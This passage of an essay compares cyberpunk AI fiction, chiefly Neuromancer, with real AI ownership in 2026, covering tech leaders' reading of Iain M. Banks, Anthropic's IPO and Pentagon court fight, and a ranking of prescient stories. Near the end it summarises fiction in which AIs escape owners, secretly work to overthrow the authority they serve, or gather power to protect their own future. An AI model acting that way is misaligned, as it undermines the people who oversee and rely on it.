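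Olear argues that no character in *Neuromancer* is an accelerationist, because they all know that giving an AI unlimited power is a very bad idea. This is nearly right, but Land might have recognised his own thinking in Case's argument to 3Jane that saying the password will at least change something.

### What the owners of AI read

The novelist Charles Stross, quoted in Willison (2023), says that powerful people in technology read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". The historian Jill Lepore, interviewed by Kane in *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, makes a related complaint about Silicon Valley's reading.

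The best collection of evidence on this question points to a different writer, Iain M. Banks. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026, in *tripleC*) gathers what technology billionaires and the heads of AI labs have said about their favourite books, and Banks comes up repeatedly. He was a Scottish socialist who wrote about the Culture, a far-future society without money in which superintelligent machines called Minds look after everyone.

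- Elon Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks describes, and named the company that manages his fortune after the Banks novel *Excession*.
- Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon was planning a television version.
- Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the series the best picture of life after human-level AI.
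- Dario Amodei of Anthropic cites *The Player of Games* in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024).

Few of the books these people name are cyberpunk. The investor Peter Thiel likes Neal Stephenson, whose *Snow Crash* (1992) is often counted as cyberpunk, but he also likes Asimov, Heinlein and Tolkien. Boucher and McAvan quote the commentator Sam Freedman, who thinks technology leaders grew up with cyberpunk but see it as a prophecy of a world they must escape. Freedman's view is almost the opposite of Stross's claim. If the owners of AI are taking their plans from fiction, Banks is a more likely source than Gibson.

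Boucher and McAvan argue that the Culture gives these readers an excuse. Its secret service, Special Circumstances, does terrible things so that good will follow. They think the Culture's admirers conclude from this that a distant paradise justifies unemployment, lost democracy and other harm today. To show how far such reasoning could go, they borrow Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10<sup>58</sup> digital lives. The ten billion people expected in the middle of this century are one part in 10<sup>48</sup> of that number. Bostrom, however, uses such numbers to argue for extreme care with superintelligence, and the paper doesn't show that any of these executives has used them to excuse harming people.

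The evidence consists mostly of public remarks, and executives may name books that make them look thoughtful. Boucher and McAvan acknowledge that fiction doesn't determine what executives do, and say it gives them a ready-made way to justify their plans. Some of the paper's details are also unreliable. For example, it says that two of Musk's rockets are named after ships in *Excession*, but the names belong to floating landing platforms and come from *The Player of Games*. The paper also calls it absurd to think that the models of the time were close to general intelligence, and AI has advanced considerably since then.

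Nobody owns the Minds in Banks's novels. They are citizens of a society without money. The men who praise these books own or run companies that sell access to AI, so they admire a future in which their main asset would no longer belong to them. They may sincerely expect that future, but in the remarks that Boucher and McAvan collect, none of them explains how or when a company would hand over its models.

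*Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?* (Wang and Farrell, 2026) suggests that the present looks more like Dick's novels of the 1960s, with their deranged billionaires and machines that claim to be conscious. The comparison doesn't require anyone in power to have read Dick.

### Anthropic, its shareholders and the Pentagon

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and the first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The offering was only about a twentieth of the company, but anyone with a brokerage account can now own a small part of the business that makes Claude, whereas Tessier-Ashpool's shares never reach the market.

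Finn, writing a month before the sale, saw a contradiction in what the industry's advocates say. They claim that AI is extremely dangerous but that they must build it as fast as possible, and that only the industry can regulate it. Going public could make this problem worse, because shareholders usually want growth. But it also forces a company to publish its accounts and main risks, which no owner in cyberpunk has to do.

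Anthropic was already fighting the American government in court over control of its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one.

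The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the majority's ruling still stood in mid-November.

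The majority worries that the owner might act through an AI the military was using, which is the reverse of the Flatline's worry. In both cases, an outsider sees only what the machine does and has to guess whose wishes it is following.

The argument seems too broad, though. Any company that trains a model or sends out software updates can influence how its product behaves. If that ability is enough to make a supplier dangerous, the Pentagon could hardly use commercial AI. The government could reply that Anthropic was a special case because it had openly tried to limit what the military did with Claude. But limits are easier to plan around when a supplier states them in advance.

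### How far the parallel goes

As in the fiction, a few owners control the most capable machines. At the end of 2026, the strongest models available to the public came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The conflict between state and company is also familiar from cyberpunk, but the two sides have partly switched positions. In *Neuromancer*, the agents of the law want tighter limits on AI, whereas in the Pentagon case the company wanted limits and the government refused them. The same government had restricted access to Anthropic's models in June, so it was not consistently for or against limits, but in both disputes it wanted to make the decision itself.

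Real AI companies also have customers. Wintermute works for one family, while OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users. That many users can notice when a model starts to behave oddly, and they can leave for a competitor. The company's decisions also matter far more, because one change to a model reaches all of them at once.

Many AIs in cyberpunk escape from their owners, but very few owners give one away. Some real developers do give away capable models by publishing the weights, so no single company controls access to them. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December.

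The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and that a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The frameworks are only useful if companies follow them, but publishing them lets outsiders compare what companies do with what they promised.

No family dynasty owns a frontier lab, though some companies resemble Gibson's clan more than their size suggests. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control most of those at Google's parent company, because founders' shares carry extra votes. Case thinks that a multinational could survive the loss of a dozen executives, but OpenAI almost didn't survive losing Sam Altman when its board dismissed him in November 2023. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he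 was back within five days.

Anthropic has tried to separate control from ownership. In 2023 it set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. The Tessier-Ashpool family, which owns the AIs in *Neuromancer*, has no such independent oversight, and its members spend long periods in cryogenic sleep.

### Which stories came closest

*Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (Yu, 2026) compares well-known stories with the way AI developed. For the ranking, Yu scores each work from zero to five on 15 features and combines the results into a score out of 100. The features fall into three groups: how people built AI, what it could do and how it reached the public. They include learning from human feedback, uneven abilities and the economics of the business.

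| Rank | Work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, Ted Chiang, 2010 | 65 |
| 2 | "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know", Ken Liu, 2020 | 62 |
| 3 | *Aurora*, Kim Stanley Robinson, 2015 | 61 |
| 4 | *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, Robert A. Heinlein, 1966 | 61 |
| 5 | *Avogadro Corp*, William Hertling, 2011 | 60 |

None of the top five is cyberpunk, and neither are the other works Yu praises, such as Richard Powers's novel *Galatea 2.2* and the film *Her*. *Neuromancer* would do badly on this test because Gibson never describes how anyone trained Wintermute, and no ordinary person uses it. The scores are one reader's judgement, and Yu agrees with Ursula Le Guin that science fiction describes and doesn't predict. The test also gives little weight to ownership, which falls mainly under economics.

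Two of the five are still fairly close to Wintermute's story. In Heinlein's novel, published 18 years before *Neuromancer*, a computer called Mike works for the authority that governs the Moon and secretly helps its subjects overthrow it. In *Avogadro Corp*, a program that improves people's emails starts gathering computing power and influence inside the company that owns it to protect its own future.

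The owner in Chiang's award-winning novella is a more ordinary company, Blue Gamma, which sells digital creatures as companions. Its customers and staff spend years teaching them. Then the company goes out of business, so the creatures don't need to escape from it. But the virtual world they live in becomes outdated, and the people who care about them have to find money to move them to a new one. Tessier-Ashpool's AIs never face this problem because the family is always rich.
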